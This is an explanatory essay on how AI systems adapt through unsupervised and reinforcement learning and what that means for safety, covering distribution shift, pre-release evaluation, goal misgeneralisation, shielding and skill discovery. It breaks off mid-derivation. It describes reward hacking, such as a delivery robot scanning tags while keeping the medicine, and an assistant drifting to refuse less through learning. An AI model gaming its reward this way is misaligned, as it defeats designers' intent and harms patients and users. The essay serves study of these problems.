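# How AI systems adapt to new environments through unsupervised and reinforcement learning, and what this means for safety

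## What adapting to a new environment means

A machine-learning system gets its behaviour mostly from data and practice, and much less from programmed rules, so its behaviour depends on where the data and practice came from. Adaptation concerns what happens when the system has to work in different conditions. Examples include a driving system in a city that none of its recordings show, a chatbot whose users start asking for something new, and a robot in an unfamiliar building. Much of the ability to adapt comes from unsupervised learning, which finds regularities in unlabelled data, and reinforcement learning (RL), which improves behaviour through trial and reward. Both matter for safety because developers test a system before they release it, and afterwards the surroundings, the system or both may no longer match what they tested.

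Suppose a delivery robot learned to carry boxes around a warehouse, and its maker tested it there. A hospital has now bought it to carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. The hospital's floors are slicker, its lifts are slow, and people on crutches come round corners. The robot may or may not work there. If it does, that could be because what it learned in the warehouse still applies, or because it learns about the hospital as it works.

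### Learning by prediction

Unsupervised learning needs no answer key, because the data already contain the answers. A training program hides part of the data, a neural network predicts the hidden part, and the program adjusts the network's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) so that the next prediction is a little more accurate. Specialists often call this variant self-supervised learning. Language models start this way, by predicting the next fragment of text. For robots, *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review of the field, gives two typical exercises, predicting the next frame of a video and reconstructing a masked patch of an image. According to the review, these exercises give networks common-sense knowledge of physics, object permanence and spatial relations. Prediction could teach object permanence because, when a trolley rolls behind a pillar, a network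 that encodes the trolley's continued existence will predict the following frames better than one that doesn't.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, tested how far this can carry a robot. The group, most of it at Meta, first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video with patches removed. The network does not repaint the missing pixels. An encoder E turns video into lists of numbers, called a representation, and a predictor P estimates the representation of the missing patches of a clip y from its visible part x. Training minimises the distance

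‖P(E(x)) − E′(y)‖

where E′ is a slowly updated copy of E. The slow copy guards against a degenerate solution in which the encoder maps every video to the same numbers and prediction becomes trivially perfect. Working with representations also spares the network details that nobody could predict, such as the position of each blade of grass in a field.

The group then used less than 62 hours of unlabelled robot video to train a second network to predict the results of arm movements. They tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no data. A person supplies pictures of the goal, the software compares them with the predicted results of candidate movements, and the arm makes the movement whose predicted result is closest. The arms grasped objects and put them in the right places without any reward or training on the task. The range of tasks was narrow, but the system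 did transfer to new places. It still needed a person to supply the goal, because even a perfect prediction of what will happen in a hospital corridor doesn't determine whether a robot should deliver medicine or drop it.

### Learning by reward

RL supplies the ranking as a number, called the reward. At each time step t, the environment is in a state sₜ, which includes where the robot is, what it is carrying and who is in the corridor. The robot receives an observation of that state, usually a partial one, and takes an action aₜ. The environment then moves to a new state and the robot receives a reward rₜ, such as 1 for a completed delivery and 0 otherwise. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy, written π, and is now usually a neural network. Nobody tells the robot which turn was right. The training algorithm lets it try different actions, including ones that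 have not led to reward before, and adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to more reward more probable.

"More reward" needs a definition, since a good action may pay off only minutes later. The sum of the rewards over a run, with later ones counting for less, is the return, and RL searches for the policy with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here E is the average over the randomness in the policy and the environment, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast later rewards lose weight. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives numerical examples. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 contributes 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 to the return after 15 steps and 0.99¹⁷ = 0.84 after 17, so the shorter path has a slightly higher return. With γ = 0.95 and ten steps a second, the effective horizon is about two seconds. A delivery a minute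 away would then add almost nothing to the return, so training would hardly ever push the robot towards waiting for a lift.

The formula contains only the programmed reward, which may differ from the outcome the designers had in mind. Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for an environment free of messes and might disable its vision so that it finds none. A policy has two returns here, one computed with the programmed reward and one with the reward the designers would have written had they thought of everything. Hacking can be defined as a change of policy that raises the first return and lowers the second.

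Suppose the delivery robot receives a reward of 1 when its scanner reads the tag at the drop-off point. In the warehouse, a conveyor takes the box at that spot, so the robot delivers the box whenever it scans the tag. On a hospital ward, the robot can scan the tag beside the door and drive off with the medicine still on board. If RL continues in the hospital with the same reward, it will reinforce this behaviour because it is quicker than delivering the medicine.

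### What shifts when the robot moves

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters later. A situation unlike those in the training data is called out of distribution. Amodei and colleagues worried most about bad decisions that are "silent and unpredictable". For example, strategies a robot learned for cleaning an office might be dangerous on a factory floor, and the robot may give no sign of the danger.

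Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort shifts by the part of the interaction that changed. They write one step of interaction, in which state s produces observation o, action a, next state s′ and reward r, as a product of five factors:

p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

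The hospital can change every one of these factors. The robot starts its runs at a pharmacy hatch instead of a loading dock. Night lighting changes the camera's images. The maker may have compressed the network to fit a cheaper chip, which can change the robot's actions even though the training was the same. The wheels slip on a waxed floor. The hospital may also penalise noise, where the warehouse rewarded only speed. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for testing policies under such conditions, also covers delays and changes of scene, such as new objects and layouts. A change of scene can affect several factors at once. For example, moving an object may change what the camera sees, how the world responds and what earns reward.

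This sorting is useful whenever someone calls a policy "robust", because a robot that copes with dim light may still fail on a wet floor. Wibowo and colleagues compared published benchmark results and ran three standard RL algorithms in a small grid world. They found that the ranking of the methods depended on which factor had shifted, and that no method came first for every factor.

A shift can also leave the agent's observations looking the same. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts 70% of its runs on the left and 30% on the right, and an accurate camera shows which side it is on. Then the proportions swap, and at the same time the camera begins to mirror its image. The camera still shows the agent starting on the left 70% of the time, so the images alone look exactly as before. The change may become apparent only when the agent moves and the image moves the wrong way.

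### A fixed policy or a changing system

The maker of the robot can leave the policy unchanged and rely on generalisation, hoping that training covered enough variety for the policy to work in a hospital. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines this problem, zero-shot policy transfer, as training on one set of contexts and testing on another. A common measure is the generalisation gap, which is performance in the training contexts minus performance in the test contexts. If the robot completes 96% of its deliveries in the training warehouses and 81% in hospitals it has never seen (invented figures), the gap is 15 percentage points. A small gap doesn't necessarily mean the policy works well, since a policy that fails everywhere has a gap of zero.

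Alternatively, the maker can let the system change with experience. This is harder to distinguish from plain generalisation than it sounds. Murphy separates the agent's internal state, which changes with every observation, from the policy's parameters, which a learning algorithm may update more slowly. So a robot with fixed weights can still register that the east lift is out of order and use the west one for the rest of the shift. Wibowo and colleagues count learning from the history of interaction as adaptation even when no weights change.

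Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three levels of continual learning by where the change is stored. It can be stored in the context, which is the record of the current session, such as a chatbot's conversation so far. A change stored there disappears when the session ends, like the robot's detour round the broken lift. The change can also be stored in an external store that the system writes to and reads in later sessions, such as a chatbot's memory feature or a map on which the robot has noted that ward 6 locks its doors at eight. Or it can be stored in the weights, if the robot trains every night on the day's recordings. The external store and the weights may belong to one user or be shared by everybody. If the robots share a map, one robot's mistaken note reaches every hospital in the fleet.

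The levels differ in how easily someone can undo a change. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, contrasts a harmful document, which a person can delete, with a harmful pattern in the weights, which nobody knows how to remove reliably. The post uses "continual learning" only for changes to the weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues use the term more broadly, which seems better suited to safety questions because a note in a file can alter behaviour too.

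According to *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), most AI systems remain static after deployment. That is a fair description of their weights, but context and memory features are already in wide use, though systems don't always learn well through them. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) measured how much leading language models gained from experience over sequences of tasks. Simply keeping earlier experience in the context beat dedicated memory systems, and agents frequently overfitted to what they had just seen or failed to reuse what they had learned.

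*Physical AI* (2026) also uses the term "continual learning" for a more cautious way of updating robots. Robots in use log their successes, failures, recoveries and human takeovers. Developers look for gaps, collect data to address them, update the policy's weights offline, and release each new version only after validating it. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude a provider's new releases from their definition because they consider such changes neither continuous nor autonomous.

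### What a test before release measures

One expression covers all of these cases. The system draws its output at random from

p(output | z, x)

where x is the current input and z is everything the system carries with it: context, stored notes, weights. After each exchange an update rule turns z into a new z, on the basis of the input, the output and any feedback. In a frozen system z keeps its release value z₀ for good. Such a system can still give different answers to the same question, but the probabilities are the same for every user on every day. This is a stricter condition than fixed weights. A chatbot whose weights never change is not frozen in the middle of a long conversation.

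A pre-release evaluation runs one fixed version on a collection of test inputs and records, among other things, how often something goes wrong. Let B(z, D) be the rate of bad outputs from a system in state z on inputs from a distribution D, and let T stand for the test inputs and U for the inputs in use. The evaluation estimates B(z₀, T). The hospital needs to know B(zₜ, U), the rate after t days of work on its own corridors. Add and subtract B(z₀, U), and the difference falls into two parts:

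B(zₜ, U) − B(z₀, T) = [B(z₀, U) − B(z₀, T)] + [B(zₜ, U) − B(z₀, U)]

The first bracket is the effect of giving the same system new inputs, and the second is the effect of changing the system while the inputs stay the same. Apart from sampling error in the test, these are the only two ways behaviour in use can differ from tested behaviour. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the robot blocks a corridor on 1% of test runs, that the unchanged robot would do so on 5% of runs in the hospital, and that the rate there is 3% after two months of learning. The new inputs raised the rate by four percentage points, and the learning lowered it by two.

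For a frozen robot, the second bracket is zero, so the result depends only on how closely the test inputs resembled those in the hospital. The robot may simply fail there, or it may show goal misgeneralisation and navigate competently to the wrong target.

For a robot that learns, the second bracket can be positive or negative. Oxford AIGI describes a bad case in which a coding assistant updates its weights on whatever satisfies users. People who object to a refusal often turn out to have a legitimate purpose, so over thousands of conversations the assistant learns to refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it. This is a thought experiment without data, but the mechanism is plausible. It would be easy to miss because average satisfaction rises while the one behaviour the evaluators had checked gets worse.

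The two brackets also interact because, as Pacchiardi and colleagues point out, a system's outputs can affect its next inputs. A robot that has learned to avoid the east lift meets different people in different corridors, so U comes to depend on z. Rerunning the old test on the current system can reveal a change, if B(zₜ, T) clearly differs from B(z₀, T), but it can't rule one out, because the system may have changed on inputs that the test doesn't contain. This is one reason why proposals for evaluating such systems track behaviour over time.

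It is best to consider the evidence on both brackets one kind at a time, because each kind has different weaknesses. Theorems hold without exception, but only under their assumptions. In simulation, researchers can change a single factor and repeat the run as often as they like, but the simulated worlds are far simpler than a real setting such as a hospital. Experiments on language models come closer to systems that people actually use, and trials with robots include physical conditions such as wet floors and worn wheels. Records of products in public use cover what happened outside experiments, but they seldom contain enough detail to identify which bracket a problem came from. The methods and rules for testing a system that changes come after the other evidence because they have to account for its findings.

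## What theory says about unseen environments and continued learning

Theoretical results address both bracketed terms in the last equation. Two concern a fixed policy that meets new inputs, and two concern a system that keeps learning. Most of this work models the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

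### Rewards that training cannot tell apart

Suppose the maker of the delivery robot replaces the reward for scanning the tag with a better one, which pays 1 only when the box leaves the robot's tray at the drop-off point. This changes nothing in the warehouse with the conveyor, because the two rewards differ only when the robot scans the tag and the box stays on board, which never happens there.

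Write a step as (s, a, s′), and call it reachable if some policy could make it happen in training. If two reward functions R and R′ agree on every reachable step, every policy has the same expected return under both. The proof takes two lines:

Every training run contains only reachable steps, so Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) = Σₜ γᵗ R′(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) on each run.

Averaging over runs gives J_R(π) = J_R′(π) for every policy π.

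If two reward functions give the same values throughout training, a training algorithm run with the same random seed will receive the same numbers in the same order under either one, and will produce the same network. An agent can therefore pursue the wrong goal even if its designers specified the reward perfectly, as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out. The designers also have to train it in situations where the right reward gives different values from the alternatives.

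A few such situations may not be enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider training on many versions of an environment, called levels, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose one warehouse in 200 has no conveyor. A policy that only scans tags loses at most 1 in that warehouse and nothing in the others, so its average return is within 0.005 of the best possible. Real training stops near the optimum, so it could stop at this policy. If 90% of the levels met in deployment have no conveyor, and ignoring the box lowers the return by more than 0.5 in each, the average return there falls more than 0.45 short of the best possible. The theorem proves only that such a policy exists among the nearly optimal ones, and doesn't model which of them training would find. They also prove that training against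 an adversary who picks the levels where the policy falls furthest short of the optimum removes the problem, at least in the ideal case.

Many systems learn their reward from people's demonstrations or comparisons of behaviour, which adds further ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions remain possible even after infinite data. Comparisons of complete runs place no constraint on the reward for unreachable steps. Demonstrations share this ambiguity and also leave open how an action's reward is divided among the states it may lead to, because behaviour depends only on the average across those states.

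That matters once the floor changes. Suppose braking in the warehouse makes the robot stop half the time and slide half the time, and the true reward is 2 for stopping and 0 for sliding. A learned reward of 0 for stopping and 2 for sliding has the same average, 1, and fits the demonstrations equally well. On a waxed floor where the robot slides nine times in ten, the true reward averages 0.2 and the learned reward averages 1.8. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's transition probabilities differ in the new environment, then for any value one picks, some reward that fits the data gives the action that value.

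This stronger result holds only if the reward depends on the state an action leads to. Even then, comparisons between short fragments of behaviour can determine the reward on every possible step, if people's errors follow the assumed pattern. These exceptions don't apply to the simple two-line argument, but that argument doesn't imply failure. Whether the system learns R or R′ depends on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well, and that bias may favour the right goal.

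### Why the best policy remembers

An agent with the right goal can still be unsure how a new environment works. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) shows that this uncertainty changes which policy is best, and demonstrates this with a guessing game.

The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and picks one of ten labels. The run ends when it picks the correct label. Each wrong label loses a point, and the agent guesses again at the same picture, for at most 20 guesses. On the training pictures, the best policy picks the right label at once and needs no memory. After training on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard RL algorithm, the agent either labeled a new picture correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label until it ran out of guesses. The experiment compared this agent with a version that guessed at random after its first mistake, and with an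 agent that tried the labels from most to least probable. All three did equally well in training, but both alternatives did better than DQN on new pictures.

In this game, the picture determines the label, but the agent doesn't know the rule that connects them, and many rules fit the 10,000 examples. Ghosh and colleagues start with a prior, a probability for each possible environment M, and update it on the training data D to get a posterior P(M | D). A test run is like drawing one environment from the posterior and letting the agent act in it without telling it which one it got. A decision process with a hidden part is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. They call this one the epistemic POMDP because the hidden part is something the agent doesn't know about a world it can see. They prove that if the true environment comes from the prior, a policy's expected return at test time equals its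 return in the epistemic POMDP.

In a POMDP the best policy generally uses memory, because what has happened so far carries information about the hidden part. Take a new picture for which training leaves three labels possible, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An agent that repeats the top guess succeeds only half the time. With a limit of 20 guesses, it makes 10 wrong guesses on average. An agent that eliminates labels in order needs

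1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.7 guesses.

An agent without memory does best by guessing at random. If it picks label i with probability qᵢ, and that label is right, it needs 1/qᵢ guesses on average, so the overall average is Σᵢ pᵢ/qᵢ. Minimising this makes each qᵢ proportional to √pᵢ, which gives probabilities of about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26 and an average of

(√0.5 + √0.3 + √0.2)² ≈ 2.9 guesses.

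Choosing the three labels equally often takes 3 guesses, so tuning the probabilities gains almost nothing, while memory saves more than a whole guess.

The elimination policy can have fixed weights, since the adaptation takes place in the context, like the robot's detour round the broken lift.

Other examples from Ghosh and colleagues bear more directly on safety. In one, with figures filled in, an action earns 1 per step in 99% of the environments that fit the training data and loses 200 per step in the remaining 1%. Always taking this action is optimal with 99% probability, but it averages −1.01 per step, while doing nothing would earn 0. In another example, two environments are equally likely. Each of two actions earns 1 in one environment and loses 2 in the other, while waiting earns 0 in both. Waiting is the best choice for an agent that can't tell which environment it is in, although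 it is not the best choice in either environment. Cautious behaviour is often like waiting in this example. Stopping to call a person is rarely optimal in a warehouse the robot has learned thoroughly, so standard training there will tend to remove that behaviour.

The proof depends heavily on the prior. If the right label isn't among the three, an agent that eliminates them one by one gains nothing from its memory. No one can compute the posterior exactly for a large neural network, so Ghosh and colleagues use an approximation they call crude. They train four policies on different random resamples of the training levels, with a penalty for disagreement. With 200 training levels per game, this method beat PPO, a standard RL algorithm, on three of four video games and matched it on the fourth.

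### Finding out what is harmful

A wrong guess in the clothing game costs one point. In a hospital, trying alternatives can do damage that nobody can reverse.

A robot may be in either of two hospitals that differ only in what an unmarked button does. In the first, the button calls a lift, and in the second it sets off the sprinklers above the medicine store. Until the robot presses the button, it observes the same things in both hospitals, so without further information it must behave the same way in both. If it presses the button, it ruins the medicine in the second hospital, and if it never does, it never gets to use the lift in the first. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, call learning purely by trying actions "hopeless" for this reason.

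Much of RL theory avoids the difficulty by assuming that every mistake is recoverable, either because the agent starts afresh after each run or because it can get from any state to any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped that assumption. They consider agents whose performance approaches the best attainable in every environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never stop exploring, because any course of action it has neglected might turn out to be better. They prove that, unless the true environment offers nearly maximal reward forever, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their word, "incapacitated". It still counts as optimal,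 because once it is in a trap no other policy would do better.

This theorem limits robot makers less than it seems to, because no robot maker needs good performance in every computable world. But designing for a narrower range of worlds relies on prior knowledge, and the robot's safety depends on that knowledge being correct. Methods for safe exploration differ mainly in the form this knowledge takes.

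In a constrained MDP, each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent must maximise its return while keeping the expected total cost of a run below a limit. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the designer can supply a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit. The algorithm runs this policy until it has enough data. It then estimates the cost of each action pessimistically, by adding to the observed average a margin that shrinks as the action is tried more often. Among the policies that stay within the limit on these estimates, it runs the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. With a probability as close to 1 as the designer chooses, every policy it runs satisfies the constraint. The paper's other algorithm is for designers who know that a safe policy exists and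 what its expected cost is, but not the policy itself. It guarantees only that the accumulated excess cost stays bounded, however long learning continues.

"Zero violation" is a weaker promise than it seems, because the constraint applies to the expected cost. If a collision costs 1 and τ is 0.01, a policy that hits someone in one run out of a hundred satisfies it. The agent must also be able to observe the costs, and it starts each run afresh. And the theory treats every state as a separate entry in a table. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), the number of runs needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows in proportion to

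S·A·H³/ε²

if small violations are acceptable, and to

S·A·H⁵/(ε²ζ²)

if they are not, ignoring logarithmic factors. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the length of a run, ε is the permitted error and ζ measures how much room the constraint leaves. A tight constraint makes learning more expensive, and so does every additional state.

Shielding puts the prior knowledge in a separate program that can override the learner's actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) requires a safety specification in formal logic and an abstraction, which is a simplified model of the environment that allows for everything it might do. Both must be supplied in advance. Software then treats safety as a game against the environment and finds all the situations from which the agent can avoid a violation whatever the environment does. The shield blocks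 any action that could lead out of those situations.

The paper's example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to two litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds, and water may not drain out at all. Opening the valve can therefore add six litres before it can be closed, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. This guarantee holds from the start of training, however bad the learner is, because the proof assumes almost nothing about it. But the guarantee depends on the abstraction. If a new pipe delivered three litres a second, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, which could add nine litres and overflow the tank.

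*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this reliance on a fixed abstraction as a key limitation of existing shields. It proposes a shield that detects broken assumptions and repairs its specification while running, though it can detect a broken assumption only after the assumption has failed. Other recent work learns the model from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the safety-relevant probabilities from samples and obtains a guarantee with high confidence. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps updating the shield as the agent learns, but assumes that the environment stays the same and that the designer knows its states and possible transitions. *RECREG* (2026) doesn't require known dynamics, but the guarantee of its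 deep-learning version depends on the learned model being correctly calibrated. None of these methods protects a robot whose model comes entirely from the warehouse, because samples from there describe only dry concrete.

Plaut and colleagues model the remaining source of knowledge, a person, as a mentor whom the agent can ask what to do instead of acting. They measure success by the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period, which is the product of the probabilities at each step. A small average risk isn't enough, because if the risk is one in a thousand per step, the chance of getting through a thousand steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. They show that, in general, an agent that asks less and less often may be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

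The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. It also requires local generalisation, meaning that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in similar situations. Under these conditions, the agent becomes almost as safe as the mentor while the rate at which it asks questions falls towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives the underlying rule, under which the agent acts if the current state is close to one it has asked about and otherwise asks.

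This seems the most natural arrangement for a hospital, where someone is usually nearby. Its weakness is that it depends on what counts as "close". If the robot's camera starts to mirror its images, as in the earlier example, the new images may still look familiar, in which case the robot would not ask.

### Learners that change their own data

Learning can also go wrong without any single harmful action, because a deployed system helps produce the data for its next update. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose model predicts that an applicant may default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Products that learn from their users have the same kind of feedback loop.

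Let θ stand for the parameters of the model, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use that model. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point z. Each retraining finds the best model for the data that the previous one produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

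ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning that changing the parameters by some distance moves the data distribution by at most ε times that distance. γ is the least curvature of the loss as the parameters vary, so a large γ means a sharply defined best model. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. Under these conditions, each retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, the distance to the stable model at least halves each time, and after ten rounds it is less than a thousandth of what it was.

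If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. For example, a fleet of robots might share a model that predicts whether the east lift will be busy. When the model predicts "busy", the robots avoid the lift and it stands empty. After retraining on that data, the model predicts "free", so all the robots go there and the lift is busy. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example with this structure, in which the model alternates between 1 and 0 forever and no stable point exists.

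A stable model is also not necessarily a good one. In another of their examples, the model predicts the flip of a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX. With squared error as the loss, the stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the optimal model, which has the lowest loss on the data it produces, is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2 and X = +1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 75%, which is exactly right, and its loss is 0.1875. The optimal model predicts 83% when the true figure is about 77%, but its loss is slightly lower, at 0.1833, because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict.

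Perdomo and colleagues also show that the stable and optimal models are close together when ε is small and the loss is well behaved. But "optimal" refers only to the programmed loss. The bank's model may be stable, accurate and close to optimal even if its predictions help cause the defaults. Similarly, if a coding assistant that learns from satisfied users becomes stable, that isn't evidence that it still refuses the requests it should.

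The model also leaves out history, because it assumes that the same θ always produces the same data, no matter when people use it. Users who have spent a year with an assistant may behave differently from new ones, and restoring last year's version wouldn't restore their earlier behavior.

### Where large neural networks differ

The loss of a large neural network doesn't have the bowl shape that γ requires, so the retraining theorem doesn't apply. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) replaces the sensitivity assumption with a different one and proves convergence without requiring the loss to be convex in the network's parameters. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, still presents the original conditions as the basic result and notes that without them repeated retraining isn't guaranteed to converge. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so particular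 networks may still converge without meeting them.

The constrained-MDP bounds have a different problem. They are proportional to the number of states, so they are useless if every image counts as a state. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are 256¹²²⁸⁸ possible images. Networks can learn from images because they treat similar ones alike, and these bounds don't model that ability.

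The same ability weakens some of the guarantees. When an agent keeps its estimates in a table, new experience with one action changes only that action's entries. A network uses the same weights in many situations, so an update for the hospital's lifts may also change how the robot behaves near people. None of the four results covers this interference, which can make a network lose earlier abilities when it learns something new.

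Finally, the argument about the unmarked button concerns an agent that knows nothing except what it has tried. A network trained on text and video has plenty of information about buttons and sprinklers before it enters a hospital, and it may avoid the harmful button without pressing it. The impossibility result doesn't apply to such a network, but none of these theorems guarantees that what it learned is true of this hospital, or establishes which of the many goals that fit its training it will pursue there. Both depend on the particular network and its training data, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

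## Simulation experiments on agents trained to adapt

Ordinary RL starts slowly when rewards are rare. A delivery robot with random weights could wander round a hospital for weeks before it happened to complete a delivery. Until then every reward is 0, and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. Practice takes few resources in simulation, so researchers can prepare an agent there long before they give it a task. They can then measure how quickly it learns tasks it has never seen.

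### Practice without a task

An agent that practises without a task still needs a reward. In unsupervised RL, the training program computes this reward, called an intrinsic reward, from the agent's experience.

The simplest kind of exploration reward is for novelty. The program counts the agent's visits to each state and gives a reward of, say, 1/N on the Nth visit, so the first look into a storeroom earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.01. Counting doesn't work for camera images because they hardly ever repeat exactly. Two widely used methods, ICM and RND, instead train a network to make predictions about what the agent observes and reward the agent for the network's errors, which shrink as a place becomes familiar. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that such rewards keep changing during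 training. An agent may discover many states and still end up with a policy that visits only a few of them, because familiar places stop earning rewards.

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, trained a whole set of behaviours, which they call skills, and rewarded each one for being recognisable. Their method, DIAYN, works like this:

1. At the start of a run, the program draws a skill number z at random and keeps it until the run ends. With ten skills, each has probability p(z) = 0.1.
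2. The policy chooses each action on the basis of the current state s and the number z.
3. A second network, the discriminator, receives only the state and estimates which skill the agent is using. It gives the correct number a probability q(z | s).
4. The agent receives the reward log q(z | s) − log p(z).
5. The program trains the discriminator to recognise skills more accurately and the policy to earn more reward.

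If the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 0.9, the reward is log 0.9 − log 0.1 ≈ 2.2. At 0.1, which is no better than chance, the reward is 0, and at 0.01 it is −2.3. A skill therefore gets the most reward in places where the other skills don't go. The algorithm also adds a small bonus for random actions, and a skill that acts randomly has to keep well away from the others to stay recognisable.

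The reward and the bonus together push up

H[Z] − H[Z | S] + H[A | S, Z]

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first two terms are the uncertainty about the skill before and after seeing the state, and their difference is the mutual information between skills and states. The last term is the randomness of the actions within a skill. DIAYN keeps H[Z] at its maximum by drawing all skills equally often. An earlier method learned these probabilities as well, and it soon drew only a handful of skills, because the skills it drew more often were the only ones that got the training to improve.

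With no task reward, a simulated two-legged "half cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk in curves, but not to walk in a straight line. The researchers then introduced a task, picked the skill that scored best on it, and continued training with the task's reward. The half cheetah, the ant and a one-legged hopper all learned faster this way than from random weights. This comparison doesn't count the practice steps taken before the task was introduced, because it assumes that practice is easy to get and only reward is scarce. That assumption is reasonable in a simulator, but much less so for a physical robot, which wears out with use.

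Later comparisons were less favourable to DIAYN. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, gave each method two million steps of practice and then 100,000 steps with a task reward. The simulated bodies were a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm, with four tasks each. Averaging their reported scores over the four tasks gives:

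| Method | Walker | Four-legged robot | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, the underlying RL algorithm, alone | 628 | 254 | 100 |
| ICM (prediction errors) | 547 | 186 | 93 |
| RND (prediction errors) | 648 | 605 | 100 |
| DIAYN (recognisable skills) | 446 | 517 | 18 |
| SD3 (their own method) | 723 | 687 | 149 |

DIAYN doubled the four-legged robot's score but sharply lowered the arm's. A maze test suggests why. DIAYN's skills were easy to tell apart but never reached the far side, because a skill can be recognisable without taking the agent far. SD3 rewards a skill for visiting states that other skills rarely visit, and adds a novelty bonus for states new to that skill. It beat plain DDPG on all twelve tasks, although two other recent methods came within about two percentage points of its overall score.

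None of these rewards distinguishes useful novelty from harmful novelty. In the example of the two hospitals, a novelty reward rewards the robot for pressing the unmarked button because it has never pressed it before. In a simulator, setting off the sprinklers does no lasting harm, because the next run starts with a dry medicine store.

### What practice can guarantee

The benchmark covers twelve tasks. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, asked how well such skills prepare an agent for any possible task.

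A policy can be described by ρ(s), the share of its time it spends in each state s, with later steps counting for less. If the reward depends only on the state, the expected return is proportional to the weighted sum Σ ρ(s) r(s). The achievable ρ form a solid shape with flat sides and corners. Because the return is a weighted sum, at least one corner is optimal for any such reward, and each corner is optimal for some reward. To have an optimal skill ready for every such reward, an agent would therefore need one for each corner.

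Methods that maximise the mutual information between skills and states put their skills at corners, so each skill is the best policy for some task, but they find too few corners. Apart from special cases, they learn at most as many distinct skills as there are states, and asking for more produces duplicates. The number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With ten states and four actions, that means at most ten distinct skills for up to 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 corners.

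The positive result concerns the average of the skills. Suppose an agent starts with the distribution ρ, learns of a reward, and changes to a new distribution ρ*. Its total cost is

regret(ρ*) + KL(ρ* ‖ ρ)

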